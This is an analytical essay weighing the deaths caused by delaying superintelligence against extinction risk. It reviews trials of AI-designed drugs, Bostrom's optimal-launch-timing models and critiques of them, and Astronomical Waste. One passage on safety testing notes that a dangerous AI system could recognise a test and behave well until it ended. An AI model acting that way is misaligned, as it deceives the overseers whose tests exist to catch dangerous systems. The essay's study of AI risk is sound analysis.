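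Most specialists were dismissive at first. In 2005, Huber Warner and 27 other scientists wrote in *EMBO Reports* that none of de Grey's proposed therapies had extended the life of any organism, and that his programme was far from plausible. In the same year, *MIT Technology Review* offered $20,000 to any biologist who could show that the programme was "unworthy of learned debate". A panel of five judges decided in 2006 that nobody had done so, though the magazine paid half the sum to Preston Estep and colleagues for the best attempt. But the judges also thought that de Grey hadn't made a convincing case for his ideas, which were mostly untested.

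One part of the programme has done better than the 28 scientists expected. In 2016 researchers removed senescent cells from middle-aged mice, and the animals' median lifespan rose by about a quarter. De Grey told Freethink that many teams have recently extended the lives of mice by repairing a single type of damage, and he infers that repairing one type helps the body to deal with others. He may be right, but nobody has yet stopped mice from ageing, and if repair works, it should show first in mice because they live for under three years.

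### What trials have found

The best-known trial of an AI-designed drug in patients tested rentosertib against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Doctors at 22 hospitals in China gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and the company published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025.

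The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo, although some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 on the placebo, but the uncertainty ranges overlap (+11 to +186 millilitres on the drug, −116 to +76 on the placebo). The result is encouraging, but a much larger trial could easily overturn it.

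Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to having a molecule ready for further testing. It then took more than four years of testing to reach the publication of this small trial. For this drug, at least, AI sped up the stage that was already shorter.

Other AI drugs have had mixed results. Recursion, an American company, used AI to analyse images of cells and found a possible treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. An early trial in 62 patients showed signs of a benefit, but these disappeared with longer follow-up, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025. A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that between 80% and 90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, a much better rate than usual. About 40% had succeeded in phase 2, which tests whether a drug works. That is close to the normal rate, although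 only about ten drugs had got that far. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but there is little sign yet that it is better than human researchers at identifying which molecules will cure a disease.

Treatments aimed at ageing itself are at an earlier stage. Unity Biotechnology tested a drug against senescent cells in 183 people with arthritis of the knee, and reported in 2020 that it relieved pain no better than a placebo. More recent hopes rest on cellular reprogramming. This method uses genes that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, but switches them on only partly, so that the cell becomes younger without losing its function. The genes can cause tumours if they stay on for too long.

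The company Rejuvenate Bio gave three of these genes to mice that were 124 weeks old. Untreated mice lived for about nine more weeks and treated ones for about eighteen and a half. The company reported that this more than doubled their remaining life, but it lengthened their total lifespan by about 7%. In January 2026 American regulators allowed another company, Life Biosciences, to start testing the same three genes in people. Doctors inject them into one eye of patients with glaucoma or a similar disease of the optic nerve. The trial mainly tests safety, so even a good result would show little about whether the method could rejuvenate a whole body.

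AI has also begun to contribute ideas. In February 2025 Google described how its AI co-scientist had taken two days to reach a hypothesis that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years developing but hadn't yet published. The hypothesis was that certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria by taking tails from different viruses. *New Scientist* then pointed out that a 2023 paper by his team, which the system had been given, already described the pieces of DNA taking viral tails. Penadés replied that the parts of the answer were public but that the AI had put them together.

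Both descriptions seem fair, and combining known facts is much of what Amodei hopes for, since he thinks biologists could have invented CRISPR editing years earlier from what they already knew. But the researchers at Imperial had spent part of their years of work testing whether the idea was true. The AI didn't run those experiments, and patients would still need someone to run them.

### Low, middle and high values

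The table below builds *a* from the main groups of causes. The percentages are judgements, chosen to match three views that informed people hold.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncommunicable diseases prevented (74% of deaths) | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| Infections, malnutrition, and deaths of mothers and newborns prevented (19%) | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Injuries prevented (7%) | 0% | 0% | 40% |
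| Share of all deaths prevented, *a* | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Probability of success, *p* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Expected deaths prevented per day, *a* × *p* × 170,000 | 10,000 | 51,000 | 107,000 |

The low column assumes that AI mostly makes existing research somewhat faster, while trials keep their present pace, ageing continues as before, and poor countries get new drugs late. Its *p* is low because, on this view, AI will probably add little to what human scientists would have found anyway.

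In the middle column, AI makes roughly the progress Amodei expects against most major diseases but slows ageing only a little. By the doubling rule, a 60% fall in death rates at every age adds between ten and eleven years of life. Daily deaths would drop by 60% at first, then climb back as the people medicine had saved grew older.

The figures in the high column depend on rejuvenation. At the yearly risk of death Bostrom assumes, about 1 in 1,400, a population of 8.2 billion would have 5.9 million deaths a year instead of 63 million, a fall of just over 90%. He also considers a much smaller gain of 20 years of life, in case ageing remains untreated. Even that would require death rates at each age to fall by more than 80%, a larger fall than in the middle column.

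The high column probably overstates the deaths prevented. Better cancer drugs are much likelier than an end to ageing, so *p* should be lower when *a* is 0.9 than when it is 0.3. A better estimate spreads the probability over several outcomes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of rejuvenation that prevents 90% of deaths, a 40% chance of good treatments for most diseases that prevent 40%, and a 40% chance of modest progress that prevents 5%. The expected share is then 0.18 + 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.36, or about 61,000 deaths a day. Half of that total depends on a treatment for ageing that nobody has yet made work in mice.

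## Weighing the toll against extinction risk for people alive now

On the person-affecting view, the deaths that count against delay and against haste fall on the same 8.2 billion people. The fourth premise, that no drawback of going faster outweighs the deaths from delay, can therefore be tested with arithmetic.

### The break-even sum

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of everyone alive. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths if it went well and would kill everyone if it went badly. Counting only lives, a year's delay is then worthwhile if it lets researchers lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. Lowering the risk by one point would save 82 million people on average, more than die during the wait, while lowering it by half a point would save only 41 million.

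If the expected share of deaths prevented is 36%, as in the mixed estimate at the end of the last section, the break-even point falls to 0.27 percentage points. Both figures are for a year of effective delay, which may require a pause of more than a year.

Counting lives makes sense if success means that bodies stay young. An 85-year-old who dies during the wait and a child who dies in a catastrophe would then each lose about 1,400 years. But if the technology would have given each person who dies during a year's delay only ten more years, those people lose 620 million life-years. In an extinction, 8.2 billion people would lose about 40 years each, or 328 billion life-years. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by as little as 0.2 percentage points.

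Whether a year of safety work can achieve this depends on how large the risk is. If the risk is 10% and researchers remove a tenth of it each year, the first year lowers it by one percentage point. If the risk is 2%, the same rate of progress lowers it by only 0.2 points, which is too little for people who expect rejuvenation to gain from waiting.

Using this calculation as a standing rule would be dangerous. A government that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year, because the benefits seemed worth it each time, would have about a 63% chance of wiping out humanity within a century (1 − 0.99^100). Even at 0.76% a year, the chance would be 53%.

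On the person-affecting view, this objection is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone alive now will be dead in a century if none of the gambles succeeds. If one does succeed and rejuvenation cuts deaths to about 6 million a year, avoiding a year's delay would no longer justify more than a 0.07% risk of extinction. But the objection does count against applying this calculation separately to each new AI model. If each model carries a small risk and brings better drugs but no cure for ageing, the risks add up while people go on dying.

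### Russian roulette and surgery

In a 2023 article, Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy called building superintelligence riskier than Russian roulette, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell has used a similar comparison. Bostrom thinks the analogy is wrong because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home unharmed. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

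He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small chance of dying each day that adds up over time. The operation may kill the patient but could otherwise add many healthy years. Waiting for a better surgeon might also make sense, if the patient lives long enough.

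Bostrom's surgery analogy is better than Russian roulette in one important way, because refusing superintelligence doesn't keep anyone alive indefinitely. But his patient has months left, and the average person has about 40 years. A closer comparison would be a healthy woman of 33 with a condition that will probably kill her at 73. Few surgeons would offer her an operation with a 20% death rate this year if the rate was falling and she could wait until 45. A failed superintelligence would also kill people who would rather have waited, whereas surgery endangers only the patient.

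### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people live another 40 years on average. If it succeeds, rejuvenation raises the average to 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that a launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people have already.

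Bostrom also calculates the highest acceptable risk of extinction for his smaller gain of 20 years, and for cases where life after superintelligence is better as well as longer. The table gives the thresholds.

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Even 33% is far more than most people would accept, and the higher figures depend heavily on rejuvenation. Suppose a successful superintelligence has a 20% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gives them 60. The average is 328 years, which makes the highest acceptable risk 88%. By this reasoning, even someone who thinks rejuvenation will probably fail should accept a very high risk for the small chance that it works.

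The 97% figure is easy to misuse because it compares launching now with never launching, while most supporters of a pause want to launch later. Bostrom thinks that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. A person could agree that launching at a 90% risk is better than never launching and still prefer to wait ten years if that would lower the risk to 30%.

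Bostrom concludes that people will live longer on average if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. He calls this "clear" in the PDF of his paper and "plausible" in the version he posted online. "Plausible" is easier to defend, since the conclusion depends on what waiting would achieve.

### How long to wait

In his next model, people choose the launch date. While they wait, they face a constant mortality hazard, *m*₀. Launching today would carry an extinction risk of *p*₀. Safety researchers remove a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, so the risk after *t* years is *p*₀ × (1 − *g*)^*t*. A successful launch lowers the mortality hazard to *m*₁.

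A person's expected remaining life then has two parts. The first is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is 1/*m*₁ years after it, multiplied by the chance that they survive until the launch and by the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting increases the last of these and reduces the one before it. The best launch date, *t*\*, is the one that makes the total as large as possible:

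*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), which expresses the yearly safety progress as a continuous rate. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today.

With Bostrom's values, *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400, or 0.07%. If researchers remove 10% of the risk each year, *r* is 0.105. A starting risk of 20% gives a delay of about 8 months:

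*t*\* = (1/0.105) × ln[0.2 × 0.130 / 0.0243] ≈ 0.7 years

With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is about 9.4 years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Around that point, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year. A launch would have saved about four fifths of them, or about 2% of the population, which roughly equals the reduction in risk. This is the same break-even calculation as before, except that it counts only the people who would have survived the launch.

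The table shows some of Bostrom's results for other rates of safety progress.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

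Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is very slow, people die during the delay while safety barely improves. Very fast progress lets researchers finish most of the work soon. The top row is alarming because it means launching with a 95% chance of killing everyone. This follows from the 97% threshold, since without safety progress the only alternatives to launching now are launching later at the same risk or never launching.

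Nobody knows the value of *g*. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk from a superintelligence that doesn't exist, let alone how much they reduced it last year. Two people with the same moral views and the same starting risk of 50% can therefore disagree about whether to launch now or in nine years, because they estimate *g* differently.

### The model and the real death toll

The hazard of 2.5% a year is over three times today's death rate. Applied to 8.2 billion people, it would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, or about 560,000 a day instead of 170,000. Bostrom uses it because he needs a constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average. Real death rates climb with age, so his model has far too many people dying in the next few years.

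This greatly changes the best delay. With today's rate of 0.76% as *m*₀ and everything else unchanged, the formula gives about 11 years for a starting risk of 20%, not 8 months. Bostrom doesn't do this calculation, and it errs in the opposite direction by making the delay too long, because at a constant 0.76% a year people would live for another 130 years on average without any help from AI.

The annual death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. The United Nations projects about 92 million deaths in 2050, nearly all of them among people who are already alive. Perhaps 6.5 billion of today's 8.2 billion people will be left by then, so their death rate will be roughly 1.35%. If the rate climbs steadily to that level from 0.76% now, the best delay for a starting extinction risk of 20% is about 9 years.

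| Starting risk | Bostrom's constant 2.5% | Constant 0.76% | Rising from 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 16 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 24 years | 20 years |

Only the first column of results is Bostrom's. The others use the same assumptions of 10% yearly progress and 1,400 years after success, which still favor the argument against delay. They suggest that someone who cares only about people alive today and thinks the risk is 20% should want a delay of most of a decade, so the extra year or two that Amodei asks for would easily be worthwhile.

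With the correction, launching at once is still best if the starting risk is 5%. It would also be best at a starting risk of 20% if researchers removed only 1% of the risk each year, because a year's work would lower the risk by just 0.2 percentage points.

The best delay is also longer if superintelligence extends life by less. If it raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the best delay for a 20% risk would be almost 11 years, even at Bostrom's own death rate of 2.5% a year. His conclusion that delays should be short therefore depends on both a high death rate now and a very low one after superintelligence.

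### Discounting and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds reasons people might not value every future year equally. Some care less about a year of life the further away it is, even if they are certain to live it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about as much as 33 years now, while the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching immediately to never launching.

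If life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, much of this caution disappears. But with 3% discounting and 10% yearly safety progress, it is never best to launch while the risk is above 34%, however good life would be afterwards. Above that level, a year of waiting improves the odds by more than people lose through death and impatience.

Risk aversion, however, strengthens the case for delay. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although the average result is the same as not playing. He models this with a curve, based on studies in health economics, in which each extra year of life adds slightly less value than the one before.

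| Version of the model, with 10% yearly safety progress | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also with life twice as good after success | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the last version, Bostrom puts the risk remaining at launch between 18% and 21%. Following the model would mean waiting up to twelve years and then taking about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

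His curve also flattens fairly slowly. A life 35 times as long as the present one is still about 14 times as valuable on it, so, without discounting, the 97% threshold falls only to about 93%. The studies behind the curve asked people about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the curve holds for 1,400 years. Someone who considers 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 should accept at most a 50% risk in the choice between now and never, and someone who holds the full cup view should accept much less.

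### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, somebody could launch superintelligence today, and safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a version with two phases. In the first, superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and on theory. The second begins when developers have a system they could deploy.

He expects safety research to speed up at that point because researchers can study the real system, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, they remove risk at an annual rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that.

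Suppose the system is five years away and researchers remove 10% of the risk each year until then. The best pause after the system arrives is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 20%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and 3 years if it starts at 80%. Many of the results in this version are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because those are the times when the model's periods of faster progress end. In the model, a pause should last as long as safety research is going unusually well, but the specific lengths come from the assumed schedule of progress.

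Bostrom also asks what would happen if a decision-maker could speed up the first phase. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 20%, it would be best to have the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, four years earlier than otherwise. His motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means that developers should move quickly towards superintelligence and be ready to slow down before deploying it, when each month of safety work achieves the most.

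In his scenario, launching superintelligence after 1.3 years carries an extinction risk of about 10.5%, compared with about 8.2% after 5.3 years. The difference of 2.2 points amounts to 182 million deaths on average. At today's rate, 248 million people die in four years. Launching earlier is therefore better if superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths. If it would prevent 36% of them, as in the mixed estimate, launching earlier saves only 89 million people, and waiting is better.

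The motto also depends on somebody being able to pause at the final stage. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a matter of months. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might also outlast its usefulness, and a worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks both sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

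If a developer hurries to gain time for a pause, its rivals may hurry too. The developer then reaches the dangerous stage sooner and still can't pause without falling behind. Bostrom's model leaves this out because it has a single decision-maker who controls both phases.

### Other cures and safety tests

The best delay would be much longer if something other than superintelligence greatly lowered death rates. Bostrom imagines that researchers become confident of cutting the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, because the extra risk of death would be less than that of waiting ten years under current conditions. He doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because trials and distribution take time. He thinks such systems are more likely to raise death rates at first, for example by helping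 people make biological weapons, and this would favour a shorter wait.

One reader objected that Bostrom considers progress in biotechnology only as a side case, although it is the most obvious other way to save the same lives. This is a fair criticism of the main results, which attribute all future gains in life expectancy to superintelligence. If human researchers would have found treatments for ageing anyway, those results overstate the benefit of haste.

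In the last version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have removed another fifth of the risk, and a system with a 30% risk, for example, fails a test 30% of the time. These tests can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. Developers who respond to the results launch sooner after a series of passes and later after a series of failures.

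In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly, because developers no longer delay systems that keep passing. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The tests also have to be reliable. A dangerous system would pass if it recognised the test and behaved well until it was over, and Bostrom's model does not include such systems.

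### What critics objected to

Bostrom was known for arguing the opposite. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", he wrote that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction, and he is one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Many of his readers were therefore dismayed that he was now calculating when a 20% risk of extinction is acceptable.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey tactic", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular moral view, which Bostrom need not share. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when the other half of the analysis may never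 appear. He says the prospect of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures what is good for people almost entirely by how long and how well they live, and largely ignores what they want. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others. He argues that grandparents' concern for their grandchildren favours waiting, while younger people's concern for their parents favours haste, so the two roughly cancel out. But he considers only concern for people alive today. Häggström wants there to be future generations, and that wish has no weight in Bostrom's model.

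Häggström guesses that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, let alone 20% or 95%, and that they would find the question absurd. He offers no survey, and people often answer strange hypothetical questions badly. Still, if most of them would refuse after thinking it over, it is odd to say a launch is in their interest. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

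Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and replied to some of the comments. The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point about preferences. He wrote that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end and perhaps to live in a world they understand, and that a count of QALYs doesn't capture any of these wishes. He also predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy and the motto to support acceleration and forget the conditions attached to them.

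Bostrom found this prediction plausible. He replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse overall. He said it might be one component of a better view, like one group of members in a "moral parliament" where different theories vote. He thought that if ethics is complicated, philosophers may have to study one part at a time. In a note above the post, he admitted that he might never do the impersonal analysis. He also stressed that the paper doesn't support any particular policy.

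Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the paper often drops the "if", as when Bostrom writes that "the appropriate analogy" is surgery, not Russian roulette. Bostrom answered that the limitation to existing people is in the title. Habryka replied that this isn't the same thing, because existing people care about the future of humanity. Bostrom thought governments care more about their present citizens than about the distant future, and noted that they spend much less on storing nuclear waste safely than on comforts for people alive now. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

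Habryka is right that the difference matters here. A person can value her own life far more than the lives of strangers in the year 3000 and still be unwilling to risk nobody being alive then. Adding even a modest preference of this kind to Bostrom's model would lengthen the optimal delay, though nobody in the discussion calculated by how much.

Habryka's other objection concerns earlier generations. Suppose a king in 1500 believed that an elixir had a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing everyone. On the person-affecting view, if the choice was between now and never, he should have made the whole world drink it. If many generations had reasoned this way, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom could answer that the king's belief was foolish, while the hope that superintelligence would transform medicine is reasonable. This is true,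 but the elixir would have been a terrible gamble even if the king had been right about the odds. People who agree are probably thinking of everyone born since, whom the person-affecting view leaves out.

Other readers thought Bostrom's models left out some outcomes. The models assume that superintelligence either succeeds or kills everyone, but one commenter was more afraid that it would obey a few powerful people and let them dominate everyone else forever. A technology that could keep people young for 1,400 years could also prolong their misery for that long, so this outcome would be as bad as success would be good. If the two were equally likely, they would cancel out, leaving no reason to take the risk.

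Another commenter suggested cryonics, such as Alcor offers, as a gamble on a longer life that doesn't endanger anybody else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to take longer over AI, but he doubted that many people would choose to be frozen. He added that if people became safe both individually and collectively, a much slower and more cautious pace would be better on the person-affecting view. His case for speed therefore rests on present death rates and other dangers, and he doesn't treat the risk from AI as small.

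### Two earlier models

The economist Charles Jones treats AI mainly as a source of wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Society has to decide how long to use AI before stopping and keeping the gains.

How long it is best to keep developing AI despite the extinction risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the best time is about 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, which many economists find at least as realistic, the best time is under five years, with a total risk of about 4%. But as Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because someone already rich gains much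 more from another 40 years of life than from more money. The daily death toll is therefore a better reason than economic growth for accepting risk from AI.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), David Binder weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the dangers that build up while the world waits, such as nuclear war. In his model, waiting is best as long as safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion each year than the annual risk from those dangers. Bostrom's timing formula follows almost the same rule. The main difference is that in Bostrom's model the danger of waiting is each person's own death.

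Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the risk from AI starts at 20%, and researchers remove 10% of that risk each year. Binder's rule then gives a wait of about 29 years, whereas Bostrom's formula gave about 9 years with the real death rate of people now alive. Binder's wait is much longer because the hazard in that model includes only what could end civilisation, and 62 million deaths a year don't do that as long as enough children are born.

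## What changes when future generations count

Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, the delay would be worse for people alive now. About 62 million people would die during the wait, while the lower risk would save only 8 million on average.

But extinction would also mean that nobody is born afterwards. If humanity lasted another million years, with 8.2 billion people alive at any time and each living for 80 years, about 100 trillion more people would live. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would therefore save about 100 billion lives in expectation. On the impersonal view these lives count too, so the delay is easily worthwhile.

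### Ten trillion lives a second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an argument for speed that involves far more lives than the daily death toll. Stars give off energy that nobody uses. A very advanced civilisation could settle other star systems and use that energy to support enormous numbers of people, so every second of delay in settling space wastes resources that could have sustained lives.

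He gives three estimates for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own.

| What supports the people | Potential lives lost per century of delay | Per second |
|---|---|---|
| All the usable energy that now goes to waste | 10^46 | over 10^36 |
| Computers around stars, running simulated minds | 10^38 | about 10^29 |
| Ordinary human bodies, ten billion per star | 10^23 | over 10^13 |

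The highest figure comes from the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Bostrom thinks it is too generous for a lower bound, because no known technology comes close to using all the energy it assumes. Ćirković argues in *Forecast for the Next Eon* that cosmology could matter in practice long before the universe runs down, if a civilisation wants to make the most of its potential.

The lowest estimate relies on the fewest assumptions about technology. The supercluster has about ten trillion stars, and ten billion people around each makes 10^23 people alive at once. If they live for about a century, a century's delay means the loss of 10^23 potential lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 30 trillion lives per second, which Bostrom gives as "over ten trillion". The daily death toll is equal to two deaths per second.

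Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living, which he considers reasonable because people usually think the same of lives today. If most future lives were miserable, settling space sooner would make things worse.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom concludes that avoiding existential catastrophe matters more than making the fastest possible progress, even though these numbers seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might delay the settlement of space by years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny part of the future, compared with nearly all of it in an existential catastrophe.

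Suppose the future would last a billion years and every year would be equally valuable. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point then adds, on average, 1% of a billion years:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years

If galaxies lasted one billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last longer than that.

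By the same calculation, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points. For people alive now, the break-even point was 0.76 points, over seven million times higher, because a year is a much larger share of the time they have left than of a billion years. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, can simplify their goal to "Minimize existential risk!"

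The 62 million deaths during a year's delay are as bad on this view as on any other. But even if humanity never leaves Earth and lasts only another million years, reducing the risk by 0.00006 percentage points would save as many future lives. If each person who died waiting lost 1,400 years of life, and future people lived for only 80, the reduction needed to make up for the loss would be about 0.001 percentage points. The case for caution therefore doesn't depend on humanity settling other galaxies.

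This argument depends on valuing distant years as much as near ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a billion years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, so a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk would justify a delay of about four months instead of ten million years. Economists have good reasons to discount money, because people in the future will probably be richer and need it less. Counting a person's happiness for less because she was born later is much harder to justify, and most moral philosophers reject it.

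Bostrom's conclusion is also less favourable to a pause than it first appears, because a permanent ban on advanced technology could deprive humanity of most of its potential, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. A pause that turned into a 50-year ban would hardly matter on the impersonal view, though it would be terrible for people alive now. But a pause that lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point and has a 2% chance of becoming permanent probably does more harm than good.

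### People who may not live to see it

In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asks what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. She will care almost entirely about people alive now, because a delay changes when couples conceive, so different children are born. Those children would not be better off without the delay, because they would never have existed.

Suppose first that nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom compares this loss with poverty, hunger and disease, and says preventing extinction should be a very important aim but not an overriding one.

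He then argues that it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that some people alive today will live to benefit, since forecasts about technology are so often wrong. Even a 1% chance could matter enormously if success meant billions of years of life with greatly expanded mental powers. He admits the benefit might be smaller, because extra resources help people less when they already have plenty. Bill Gates, for example, doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money.

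If the benefit is that large, this utilitarian urgently needs humanity to survive and the people alive now to live until the technology arrives, and these aims can conflict. Bostrom says the utilitarian must balance "the risk of people dying of old age" against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, whereas someone who counts all possible lives should always choose safety.

Bostrom described the conflict between urgency and caution in 2003, and his 2026 models quantify the part that concerns people alive now.

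### Bringing all of history forward by a day

Faster progress may not make history as a whole better, even if it leaves the risk of extinction unchanged. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines moving every kind of progress forward by the same amount, so that each later stage of history arrives sooner. He finds that the value of this depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end.

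Suppose only five days of history remain. Today is worth 1 unit, and each later day is worth 1 unit more than the day before.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 15 |
| A day sooner, end date fixed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | – | 20 |
| A day sooner, end comes a day sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | – | 14 |
| A day later, end date fixed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | 11 |
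| A day later, end comes a day later | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |

If the end date is fixed, people skip a day worth 1 and gain a day worth 6 at the end. If the end date also moves a day earlier, they skip the same day and get nothing in return. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

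Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the general rule. If *v*₀ is the value of a day now, *v*ₑ the value of a day at the end, and *d* a small number of days by which history moves forward, then approximately

*Gain with a fixed end* = (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d*

*Gain with a moving end* = −*v*₀ × *d*

Neither formula includes how long humanity lasts. An extra day near the end is worth the same whether the end is a thousand or a billion years away, unless life keeps getting better in the meantime.

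The date of humanity's end is fixed if humanity survives until the sun burns out or an asteroid hits the Earth. The date depends on what people do if they use up their resources, their institutions decay, or they destroy themselves with something they invented. This is also true of a catastrophe caused by AI, because inventing the dangerous system sooner would bring the catastrophe forward.

On the impersonal view, the death toll argument is therefore incomplete. It includes the 170,000 deaths on the skipped day but omits everything the other 8.2 billion people do that day. If history also ends a day earlier, skipping the day is a gain only if the day was bad overall. Skipping it can still be very good for people alive now, because they reach the cures before they die, but future generations lose a day as a result.

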